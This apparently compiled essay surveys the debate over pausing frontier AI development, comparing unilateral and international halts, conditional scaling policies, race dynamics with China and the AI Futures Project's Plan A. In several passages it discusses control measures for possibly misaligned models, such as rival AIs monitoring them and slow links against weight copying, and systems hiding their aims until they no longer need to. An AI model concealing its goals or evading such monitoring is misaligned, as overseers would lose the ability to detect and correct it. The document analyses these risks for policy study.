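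After the June statement, a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed that Anthropic stop capabilities work for three months anyway and let outsiders verify that it had stopped. The writer expected this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, and doubted that others would catch up much in so short a time. The precedent was Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public, after which the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute.

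One reader replied that a company can make such a gesture only once, that it was unlikely to spread, and that Anthropic would have more influence if it kept its market share. Another thought it would work better later, when researchers at more companies were worried. A third pointed out that Mythos posed a specific danger that outsiders could understand. If Anthropic stopped over a vaguer fear and resumed three months later having achieved little, people might take the next warning less seriously. Three months could also erase a company's lead, so Anthropic could lose its position if the others didn't stop too.

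### If one country stops

Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he feared a pause on large training runs in the West alone would drive AI development into "laxer jurisdictions". A commenter asked which jurisdictions he meant, arguing that Silicon Valley was already close to the laxest place on Earth for technology companies and that nowhere else seemed ready to take over its researchers and chips.

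Christiano answered that if the West paused, any country that had not paused would be laxer by comparison. He did not think any country's rules meaningfully reduced catastrophic risk at the time, but the United States, the European Union and Britain seemed by far the closest to having rules that would. He conceded much of the commenter's point, agreeing that talent and hardware do not move freely and that an American pause would therefore slow AI development materially. He expected later catch-up growth to cancel some of the delay, but did not know whether it would cancel 10%, 50% or 90%. At those rates, a one-year pause would leave a lasting delay of between about five weeks and eleven months. He remained ambivalent because he thought a year's pause was worth much less in 2023 than it would be later, and would shift work to places less inclined to regulate.

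In a 2025 forum discussion, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued that the later year matters more. When two countries are nearly level as they approach superintelligence, neither has slack, meaning time it can spend on alignment without falling behind. A country that slows down early without a binding agreement uses up slack it will need when the danger is greatest. Shulman supported international agreements and wanted campaigners to ask for one under which each state would regulate its own companies. He compared a one-sided pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once. He thought smaller one-sided reductions that left a deterrent could be a useful gesture, but that letting a rival draw level in AI would do far more harm.

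Another participant described three ways this could turn out differently. The country that kept going might gain a large enough lead to have more slack than anyone before. It might feel less rushed and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the paused country's models and smuggling in its chips. The participant suggested imagining that China credibly paused alone, then asking how many of the benefits would also follow if the United States did so instead. Shulman thought the first two outcomes were less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but he expected the gap to shrink anyway and most of the slowdown to come early, when it helps least.

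Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, put more weight on other countries' imitation of American research. She thought they would take longer to reach the same insights without American frontier work to follow, so even a one-sided pause would make the world safer than no pause. Her group's parent campaign wants an international pause but has also said individual countries should start immediately.

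The American lead over China is short enough to make Shulman's concern practical. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7%. These figures are compatible because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

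MIRI first responds to the race objection by saying that it does not propose a one-sided stop. Scher and colleagues largely accept the objection when it is applied to such a stop. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the pause on everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries together could bring nearly every other state into an agreement, or suppress the projects of those that refused.

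This answer is complete only if the campaign succeeds worldwide. Shulman advised considering failure as well, and being wary of intermediate goals that would do great harm if no global agreement were reached and would only slightly improve the chance of reaching one. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought other countries might take an American law as a signal to follow.

### How much it matters who is first

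MIRI's second reply comes from Rob Bensinger, and would apply even if only the careful developers stopped. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, he wrote that, to a first approximation, the future looks no brighter if the most responsible organisations build AGI first than if the least responsible do. The responsible ones might avoid destroying the world themselves, but they could do that just as well by shutting down. He did not think they could safely use their system to stop others from building one, so someone else would cause the catastrophe anyway.

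Rohin Shah strongly rejected the premise that building smarter-than-human AI soon will almost certainly kill people, no matter who builds it. He thinks the outcome could depend on how careful the builder is, so he worries about pauses that hold back the most careful companies, including national rules that don't bind foreign companies.

A formula shows how much depends on this disagreement. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a careless developer builds superintelligence first, and *q* the risk if a careful one does. Both must include what other developers do afterwards, which was Bensinger's point. Let *s* be the amount by which a one-sided stop raises the chance that the careless developer comes first. Losing the lead then adds *s*(*r* − *q*) to the total risk, so the stop is worth making if

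risk removed in other ways > *s*(*r* − *q*).

A stop could reduce risk by, for example, giving safety researchers more time or persuading other developers to stop too. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. The last column assumes that before the stop the careless developer had a 30% chance of coming first, that a general stop would cut the total risk to 5%, and that the only benefit of stopping is persuading others to stop.

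| Assumptions | Risk added by losing the lead | Chance of a general stop needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.95, *q* = 0.94, *s* = 0.5 | 0.5 percentage points | 0.6% |
| *r* = 0.3, *q* = 0.1, *s* = 0.5 | 10 percentage points | 48% |
| *r* = 0.3, *q* = 0.1, *s* = 0.1 | 2 percentage points | 15% |

Someone who shares Bensinger's outlook would choose values of *r* and *q* like those in the top row, where stopping alone adds almost no risk. With the values in the middle row, stopping raises the total risk from 16% to 26% unless it helps in some other way. The bottom row is close to the case of a developer that uses up part of its lead and restarts before anyone overtakes it. The careful developer is still much safer than the careless one in this case, but stopping barely changes who comes first.

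The LessWrong writer who wanted Anthropic to pause gave a different argument for treating *r* and *q* as nearly equal. If a sufficiently capable AI can solve alignment, even a careless leader will use it to do so, because no developer wants to lose control of its own system. If alignment is extremely hard, the careful developer will fail too. The argument leaves out the cases in between, where a solution exists but takes time or money that a careless developer would not spend. Most conditional-scaling researchers assume the problem is of this kind.

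The gap between *r* and *q* can also be large for reasons unrelated to alignment. Suppose two countries are equally likely to lose control of superintelligence, but one of them would use a system it did control to make a dictatorship permanent. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. Some assume that nothing is nearly as bad as extinction, and others assume that nobody will control superintelligence anyway. He does not think either assumption is safe enough to justify ignoring permanent authoritarianism.

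Anthropic relies on a similar judgement in a separate paper about 2028, which argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape its rules. It says democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company supports both a coordinated slowdown and a continued American lead, and how compatible these are depends on the terms of the slowdown. A freeze that kept everyone in place would preserve the lead, but a long pause that covered only training could erode it.

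Shah thought the race objection was much weaker against conditional pauses. He expected them to come later, when progress would be slower, to be temporary, and to have enough support for governments to enforce them on every relevant developer. So far, progress has not slowed, and the length of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling faster than before. If a conditional pause began during rapid progress, a careful developer could lose its lead within months.

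### Using a lead to stop everyone else

Bensinger's argument assumes that a careful developer cannot use its lead to keep others from building dangerous systems, but some people propose doing that. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team examined a plan it called the US National Project, drawing on proposals by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei. Under this plan, the American government would race to build advanced AI, then use it to take control of AI development worldwide.

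According to the team, the project would have to keep its lead over other countries, keep advanced AI away from terrorists, and avoid a war with rivals who realize where the project is heading. It would also have to overcome any limits in hardware or software and build a system that is not misaligned. Then it would have to turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else, without anyone inside the government using that advantage to seize power. The team thought several of these tasks looked very difficult and the project would be unacceptably dangerous.

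It compared the project with a halt and two other scenarios. In "Light-Touch", companies continue much as they do now, with little government intervention. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep development slow by threatening to wreck one another's projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
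| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgements, not the output of a model, and they favour the halt in one respect. The halt's low ratings assume that it is working, though the team lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback, while the national project's high ratings already include its chance of failing. If a halt collapsed after three years, the world would return to the situation in one of the other rows, perhaps with a smaller American lead. A supporter of the project could fairly ask for the halt's ratings to be weighted by its chance of lasting.

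The table is still useful against the race objection, because people who raise that objection often assume that a careful leader would know what to do with its lead. By most estimates, a lead of a few months over China is not enough time to solve alignment, and the leader would also have to prevent theft, sabotage and war during those months. Carlsmith is also wary of this route. He worries most about forms of restraint that concentrate power, especially those in which one country gains overwhelming military strength from AI and enforces the rules on everyone else. The same worry applies to some extent to MIRI's halt, and the team acknowledges this by rating the halt's risk of a lasting bad regime as medium.

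### If everyone stops except cheats

Under a worldwide halt, the least careful developer would be one willing to break the law or a treaty. Whether it could take the lead depends mostly on how long it could work undetected. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that they use general-purpose inputs, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. They cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent for checking compliance, but such arrangements took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark did not think the world had that long.

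Bensinger was less worried about secrecy in large organisations. If Google DeepMind gave a detailed, concrete promise that it had suspended frontier work, he could easily be 75% confident that it was true, though it would be hard to reach 95%, because he thought many people would have to conspire to cover up a plain public lie. He also accepted that somebody, somewhere, would eventually pursue such research in secret, and that relying on promises alone would then get everyone killed. Secrecy becomes easier if AI systems do most of a project's research, because fewer people need to know about it and so fewer can report it.

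MIRI's draft relies on counting chips and inspecting the sites that hold them. Carlsmith agrees that compute is the most promising thing to control, but is much less confident about controlling algorithms. He cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a cheater with one-tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, or in about 15 months if methods improve sixfold a year. A halt would probably slow these improvements, because fewer people would work on them, with less compute for experiments, but automated research could speed them up.

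A cheat could also start from a model that someone else had already released. Since January 2026, the best models with openly available weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. This gap was about eight index points, which would be closer to seven months at the index's longer-run rate, so the conversion from scores to time is rough. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two kinds of model on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be the better guide to ability. Even on the private tests, a secret project that began with an open model would be less than a year behind the frontier when the halt began.

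Governments would have to monitor research very closely to be sure nobody was improving such a model. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed for high confidence would quickly become frightening, much more so than controls on chips. He compares the problem to the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge secret programme because the treaty had no effective way to check compliance. If states expect their rivals to continue algorithmic research in secret, they may do the same, and the race would continue with less compute.

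Carlsmith's conclusion falls between those of the two camps. He thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI able to end the world. For pauses lasting decades, he considers cheating through better algorithms a serious and potentially fatal obstacle. MIRI thinks the world may need decades, so even if the kind of halt Carlsmith expects succeeded, it might end before MIRI believes it would be safe to resume AI development. A commenter under Christiano's essay was more pessimistic, guessing that a strong treaty, once in force, would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50% because of the difficulty of alignment and problems with enforcement.

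Carlsmith would use the time mainly for alignment research, much of it done by AI systems, and would let development resume in approved steps. He therefore needs a way for rival countries to judge whether a new model is safe. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model without passing those methods to competitors, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. No inspector would be neutral enough to do this between the United States and China. Each government would expect its secrets to reach the other government, and then any covert project. The leading country might have to give up its whole advantage in algorithms to get approval.

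This difficulty is worse for an international conditional pause than for a halt. A conditional pause has to let developers continue once they meet the conditions, so someone must keep examining the most advanced models. MIRI's draft requires developers to open some training runs to American and Chinese inspectors, but it bans the large runs that would contain the most valuable secrets.

Carlsmith also objects to waiting for near-certainty about safety, because other dangers continue during a halt. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from sources other than AI at about 0.1%, and a person's average yearly risk of death at about 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks delay could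 easily meet that threshold for several years, though perhaps not for decades. If unapproved projects were catching up, he would also let the safety standards for approved projects change, because waiting for a perfect safety case could let an unapproved project finish first.

### Whether rivals would stop if others did

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to race if the other races and to hold back if the other holds back. In his example, each of two countries thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones the two countries would have imposed.

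Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and a world its rival leads at *v*, and expects a result halfway between 1 and *v* if both go slowly. When the rival is going slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Going slowly is then better if the country thinks its rival's world is worth more than about a ninth of its own (*v* > 0.11). But when the rival is rushing, a country that goes slowly gets only 0.4*v*, compared with 0.5 if it rushes and wins. Both rushing and both going slowly are therefore stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

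Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has made a similar conditional offer. Neither offer requires the company to go first. Anthropic's also depends on verification methods that do not yet exist, which the company says it will help develop.

A government that considers the danger imaginary would keep going even if everybody else stopped, so it is not in a stag hunt. Carlsmith regards this as one of the main ways the real situation could be worse than his model. Even countries that fear the danger will race if each is certain that the other will refuse to stop, and by racing, each gives the other a reason to refuse. Geo News reported that American officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that any slowdown would hand China a decisive advantage, while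 President Trump said in the same period that he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing.

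## Whether to stop now or when a danger sign appears

MIRI wants a halt to begin as soon as governments can agree on one. Researchers who favor conditional scaling would rather wait for signs of serious danger. They accept some risk of stopping too late because they think a later stop would give safety researchers better models to study and would probably last longer.

### What researchers might gain by waiting

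In 2023, Rohin Shah made the main case for waiting to pause. Much of the alignment research that excited him needs access to powerful models, and a later pause would leave researchers with stronger ones. People would also have more experience handling such models in real use, which he expected to help mostly against misuse and social disruption. By then, clearer evidence of danger should also have made more people willing to stop, so the pause should last longer.

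If developers need five more years of work to reach superintelligence, and development doesn't speed up after a pause, a two-year pause delays it to year seven, whether the pause begins now or in year four. A later pause therefore delays superintelligence more than an early one only if it lasts longer. Shah thought it would, but said he was very uncertain.

Nora Belrose supported the point about stronger models by pointing out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally trained toy systems. MIRI led the field in those years and has since said that its research largely failed. This history is decent evidence that language models helped alignment research, but weaker evidence for waiting any longer to halt, because researchers would keep today's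 models during a halt.

If developers wait for a danger sign, they may stop too late. Shah proposed setting the trigger early, for instance by stopping once a model passes ten or more of ARC Evals' tests of autonomous ability, which he thought would make this risk tiny. David Manheim wanted a pause to start within two years and last until there was a treaty, but he did not mind making it conditional. He thought the remaining warning signs were less than two years away, so Shah's pause might begin before his own.

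In a later forum exchange, a defender of RSPs argued that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have prevented a great deal of useful alignment research and barely reduced catastrophic risk, compared with a pause when the original RSP implied one. His opponent, who wants governments to slow AI down now, partly agreed. The opponent thought a short pause in the past few years would have been useful mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. Ideally, the opponent would have stopped progress at about the level expected for early 2027. But nobody was close to coordinating a global pause within a year, so the opponent concluded that people should ask for a stop as soon as possible.

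The two differed by a few years at most on the best moment to stop. Much of the dispute over timing is about how long it takes to arrange a stop. If negotiations take five years and campaigners wait for the danger sign before they start, the stop will come five years late.

### Christiano's tenfold estimate

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano guessed that very good responsible scaling policies, backed by international regulation, could cut the risk of catastrophe about tenfold. He guessed this because he expected clear danger signs to appear first, at which point realistic requirements would lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. He was well over 90% confident that the first trigger in Anthropic's policy would come before an irreversible catastrophe.

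The estimate combines the chance *w* that a clear warning comes in time with the chance *m* that people who get the warning then manage the danger or hold off. The policy removes a share *wm* of the risk, so a tenfold cut needs *wm* = 0.9. Christiano explained in the comments that his figure reflected the chance of getting the evidence in advance, assuming the rules were carried out very well, which means he took *m* to be close to 1. But he thought it extremely hard to manage such risks even once they are visible, and that almost all of the danger comes from failing to do so. If *m* were only 0.5, even a warning that was certain to arrive would only halve the risk.

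One commenter called the tenfold claim "wild". The commenter thought that outcomes depend mostly on how hard alignment is, and that the difficulty probably falls outside the narrow range where a few more years of work would decide the outcome. During the exchange, the commenter raised their own estimate of the reduction from about 1.15-fold to about 1.25-fold. A contributor to *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) thought a fivefold cut was achievable, but started from a higher risk estimate than Christiano and so did not expect RSPs to bring the risk down to 1%.

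The table applies each estimate to the same starting risk of 60%, which is the commenter's figure and much higher than Christiano's.

| Estimate | Reduction in risk | What a 60% risk would become |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, very good RSPs with international regulation | 10-fold | 6% |
| *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, RSPs | 5-fold | 12% |
| The commenter, very good RSPs, at the end of the exchange | 1.25-fold | 48% |
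| The commenter, very good RSPs, at the start | 1.15-fold | 52% |
| The commenter, a strong international treaty | 1.2-fold | 50% |

The commenter expected the treaty to have about as little effect as the RSPs. Someone with these views has little reason to prefer either camp's policy, because neither does much about the difficulty of alignment. In March 2026 the commenter marked the treaty forecast as no longer their view.

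Some of the gap arises because the two meant different things by "very good". The commenter took it to mean roughly the best 5% of the RSPs that people could realistically hope for. Christiano was picturing something closer to the political will that a global moratorium would need, with the rest of the world imposing export controls on countries that lagged behind. His tenfold figure therefore describes a near-best case, and comparing it with a realistic forecast for a halt would be a mistake.

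They also disagreed about what a pause achieves. Christiano argued that a world that had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years over safety would be making an unusually large effort. He thought a high effort could be a thousand times larger than a low one, and that AI systems used with extreme caution could add even more. If researchers still failed, he saw perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off for many years, until other technologies or better institutions changed the situation. The commenter first gave a thousandfold increase in effort about a 5% chance of changing the outcome, then raised this to about 20%.

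They also disagreed about how accurate the tests needed to be. Christiano thought regulators needed a consistent standard that would classify more than 90% of unsafe systems as unsafe, even if it got some systems wrong. The commenter thought 90% was too low, and that a stricter standard would mean a longer pause. If a test misses one dangerous model in ten and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 41% for five dangerous models and 65% for ten. Christiano replied that the errors would not be independent. Once the leading developers had stopped and studied their halted systems for years, he argued, anyone who claimed to be the only developer to have solved safety would face extreme scrutiny.

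That answer is reasonable once the world has stopped frontier AI development, but it helps less with the first dangerous model, which developers have to recognise without any such experience.

Opinions differed even among people who liked the essay. One commenter, who had helped draft the methods for Anthropic's tests, agreed with nearly all of it and accepted that a single company could defend carrying on. But the commenter saw perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that better fine-tuning and supporting software could overcome the key limits of the AI agents that existed in 2023, and thought that someone who ran the whole world should not take that chance by scaling up further.

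### Why MIRI would not wait

Scher and colleagues respond to the proposal to "wait and pause later". They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so nobody knows which training run will produce the first dangerous model. They would therefore set conservative limits rather than try to stop just before that run. They add that progress can be sudden, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

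They also point out that Shah wanted regulators to evaluate a model after training, so a dangerous model would already be a file on somebody's computers by the time regulators discovered the danger. If running it could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. The same is true of a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find methods efficient enough to make up for limits on chips. MIRI's draft agreement concentrates on training, and its designers say that controls on use would have to be more invasive.

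A later stop would also be harder to enforce, partly because there would be more chips in more places. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government data centres probably did not exist yet, but that governments might start building them as they saw the strategic value of superintelligence.

The argument about prediction shows only that a trigger needs a safety margin, not how large it should be. Anthropic tried to build such a margin into its first policy. The argument about use is stronger, especially if AI systems are already speeding up AI research, as METR thinks they are at Anthropic. That speedup would make waiting riskier, but it is also a problem for MIRI, because its 2025 draft mostly leaves existing models alone.

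### Soares's review of the companies' policies

Nate Soares had made a similar argument about the companies in 2023. The British government had asked seven of them to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling". In the review that MIRI published, Soares wrote that there was no such thing, because any technical work that brought smarter-than-human AI closer carried an unacceptable risk. He still thought it good that companies had begun to write down when they would pause.

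Soares objected that the most conscientious developers planned to scale up by default and gave vague conditions under which they would stop. He thought the situation would look far less dire if they promised not to scale unless they really needed to, and if they listed what would count as a need. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, which it often will be with systems that nobody understands well.

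He then asked what anyone would do if the tests worked: if a leading company found a danger and announced that it could not go on safely, while small research groups were not far behind. He did not expect the problems to be easy to fix. He thought researchers might identify many dangers that they could not remove until long after the technology was cheap and widely available, and he wanted governments to have a plan for that case.

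A responsible scaling policy (RSP) binds only the company that adopts it. In 2026 the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a company that stopped for two years would probably see others pass the level at which it had stopped, unless governments held them back too. Christiano acknowledged that voluntary action was not enough and wrote that the most realistic approach was regulation and eventually international coordination. A conditional pause therefore depends on much of the same regulation and coordination as an immediate halt, and someone has to set these up before a danger sign appears.

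Soares gave every company's policy an F but still ranked them. He put Anthropic's first, mostly because Anthropic seemed to take its higher danger levels more seriously, with OpenAI's close behind. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's were well below those two, followed by Amazon's and then Meta's. Matthew Gray, who read the documents more closely for the same review, rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's about equal and persuaded Soares to put DeepMind's above Microsoft's. Soares thought evaluations were useful mainly because they might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner.

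### Whether AI could do the alignment research

The most ambitious argument for waiting is that AI systems might do the alignment research themselves. If developers stopped just below the level at which a system becomes uncontrollable, they could put an enormous number of AI systems to work on alignment. OpenAI set up a team, since disbanded, to automate alignment research, and Anthropic's alignment science team has made it a key focus. If the plan works, halting too early would deprive researchers of their best tool.

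Scher and colleagues grant that the plan might work for developers much more cautious than today's, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. They doubt that the first human-level systems could solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but are more dangerous to create. The plan also requires either that these systems are already aligned and honestly trying to help, or that people can get useful work out of systems that are not. Scher and colleagues consider each of these unlikely, and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

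Experiments from 2026 support both sides. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each kind of misbehaviour came with a measurement, so the agents could try an idea, look at the score and try another.

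One critic of MIRI's draft answered that alignment research needs more than time, and that smarter AI assistants, stronger models to experiment on, computing power, money and talent also help. The critic would therefore try to find out what researchers can do safely, and let them work on the most capable models they can study at minimal risk.

### The exchange between MacAskill and Bensinger

William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written widely on risks to humanity's future, expressed the same hope in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In that period, he argued, people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align each new generation of models. Humans would align a system somewhat below human level, then work with that system to align the next one, and so on. He said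 the book's proposed ban was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracted people from more concrete measures.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that this hope depends on several disputed claims all being true, including that progress will be gradual and that the companies' methods will keep working. He thought it hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, and he argued that nobody would let their family board a plane with those odds. He wrote that slower progress would help only in the way that having ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold.

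Bensinger had also read the review as a call for governments to let companies race without intervening. MacAskill denied believing this. He put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, and thought that people who estimated anything from 1% to 40% should pursue every measure that helps a little, including ways to slow an "intelligence explosion", the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research. His best guess was that fully automating this research would fit three to five years of progress into one, with a 10–20% chance of much faster progress.

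For this reason he leaned, with some wavering, towards the unusual view that faster progress now would be mildly good. If the explosion began earlier, fewer chips would be available, so it would run more slowly, and society would recognize the danger sooner. On this view, a slowdown today directs effort at a comparatively safe period and may make the dangerous one worse. One commenter replied that nobody governs the explosion, and that if it comes soon, the systems it produces will not be aligned.

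MacAskill reasonably challenged the book's confidence, asking how anyone could be so sure that all the work done before superintelligence, with AI help and extra time, would fall short. He also said he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and still thought a global moratorium was the only workable way to reduce it. MIRI's technical team comes close to that argument, though, when it says that even a 10% chance of extinction should justify a halt.

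Bensinger's best point still holds despite the misunderstanding. Anyone who wants to slow down at the critical moment needs a way to do it, and governments have to create it beforehand. Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, defended MacAskill's review and rejected the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but he agreed that the option to slow down later would be extremely valuable. Bensinger replied that the first priority should then be to discuss how to get that option.

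MacAskill also described how asking for too much too soon can backfire. He had tried to interest a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development", thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill suspected this was largely because of Yudkowsky's article in TIME. This is a single anecdote, and MIRI can point to officials who took the danger seriously after reading the same article.

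### Plan A, a stop near the top of human ability

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to combine early control with a late pause. It is a year-by-year scenario that its creators recommend rather than predict. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the aim as slowing AI down until the world is ready for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers".

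The two governments take control of the supply of AI chips and track down existing chips. The project expects them to find about 98.5%, which they move into data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and put those systems to work on alignment.

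In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks here only for himself, explains why the plan does not call for stopping sooner and waiting. He sees the collapse of the agreement as the largest risk of going too slowly. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades but broke down after 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also succeed after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and methods improve, dangerous training runs would eventually fit on hardware that nobody can track.

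One supporter of Plan A estimated a 35–40% chance that such an agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within five years. If that rate stayed constant, the agreement would have a 36–42% chance of lasting ten years intact and only a 5–8% chance of lasting thirty. The thirty-year figure is probably too low, since an agreement that survives its early years may well become sturdier. Still, the estimate explains why supporters want the best researchers they can get, including artificial ones, while the agreement lasts: if it failed after three years, the world would still have the work done in that time.

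Because these systems may not be trustworthy, the plan relies on "control", which means arranging things so that a system could do little harm even if it tried. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. AI systems from rival companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report suspicious behaviour to people, while other teams keep attacking the defences to find weak points. Researchers would next use better data, redesigned training and tools for looking inside models to make expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Large numbers of these systems would then try to develop others that people can understand far better, or even prove safe. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue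 indefinitely.

Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but a few years might be enough with a billion aligned systems thinking a hundred times faster than people. Even then, he thinks a few months would be too short, because developers may have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence, and because some failures are hidden, since a clever misaligned system may conceal its aims until it no longer needs to. Even if governments adopted Plan A, he would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The project puts the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5–20%.

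Some critics of Plan A want a full halt because they think the plan would fail technically or that alignment is too hard. Mowshowitz includes this reaction, "We need a full pause", in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Sceptics tend to think that any system able to do the difficult parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to use. One supporter of the plan thought people could plausibly get vital work out of such systems while keeping them under control, but said he was not confident of it.

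One defender of the halt argued that the two plans are closer than their supporters admit. Governments that had carried out all of Plan A would need only two or three more steps for a complete shutdown, so it made little sense to call one plan feasible and the other hopeless. A supporter of Plan A agreed that a halt was not obviously harder to win politically, since Plan A would automate much of the economy and many voters would hate that. He said he would like to wait until people had enhanced human intelligence, if the world were good enough to manage it. His main worry was that a long pause would break down, as such agreements often had in war games he and his colleagues ran. He also thought a major drawback of MIRI's draft was that it would greatly slow practical safety research.

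Plan A is also a weaker argument for waiting than its late pause suggests. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the agreement has to be in force soon afterward. So governments would need to start tracking chips and negotiating almost immediately, as MIRI also asks.

### Who has to prove what

Under a conditional pause, the burden of proof shifts when a test triggers. Until then, developers may continue and somebody else has to find the danger. Afterwards, in Shah's version, the developer has to show that the harm will not arise. Under a halt, the burden is always on those who want to build. In Plan A, it rests on both governments, which must agree before the ceiling rises and be very certain that the systems are aligned before giving them any real authority.

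How much the choice between stopping now and waiting for a danger sign matters depends on how good the tests are. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, a model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models can hide the danger from the tests, that chance rises to about 12%. A rule that lets developers proceed unless a test raises an alarm would allow the 12% risk, while a rule that requires positive evidence of safety would not.

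A defender of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter objected to the assumption, common in discussions of responsible scaling, that any pause will be temporary and end "once" the right safeguards exist. Developers might not know how to make the next generation of AI systems safe, or it might be impossible. A company that pauses until it believes its systems are safe also remains under competitive pressure to reach that conclusion quickly. The defender wanted outside bodies to impose the limit and decide whether the developer had shown enough evidence of safety.

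Soares suggested that such a body could have independent actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, estimate how much danger each company creates. In the purest version, the company would immediately pay a matching premium to everyone on Earth, since it puts everyone at risk. He also considered requiring developers to show that they understood how a model works before they scaled further. He doubted that a regulator could run such a scheme well, and would drop it if it got in the way of a complete halt.

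Christiano thought Anthropic's first policy was a significant step forward, but he objected that Anthropic could change it by publishing the new version and getting its own board's approval. He wanted effective independent oversight instead. Without it, a company that wanted to resume could change what it had to prove before doing so.

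## Whether companies keep conditional promises to stop

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its first responsible scaling policy, which was to pause training if a model reached a danger level before the safeguards for that level were ready. Paul Christiano had warned in 2023 that the company could do this just by publishing a new version of the policy. Conditional scaling depends on such promises, because tests and thresholds reduce the risk only if a bad result stops the developer.

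### How the promise worked while it lasted

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. The company never reached that point, but the policy still affected its actions.

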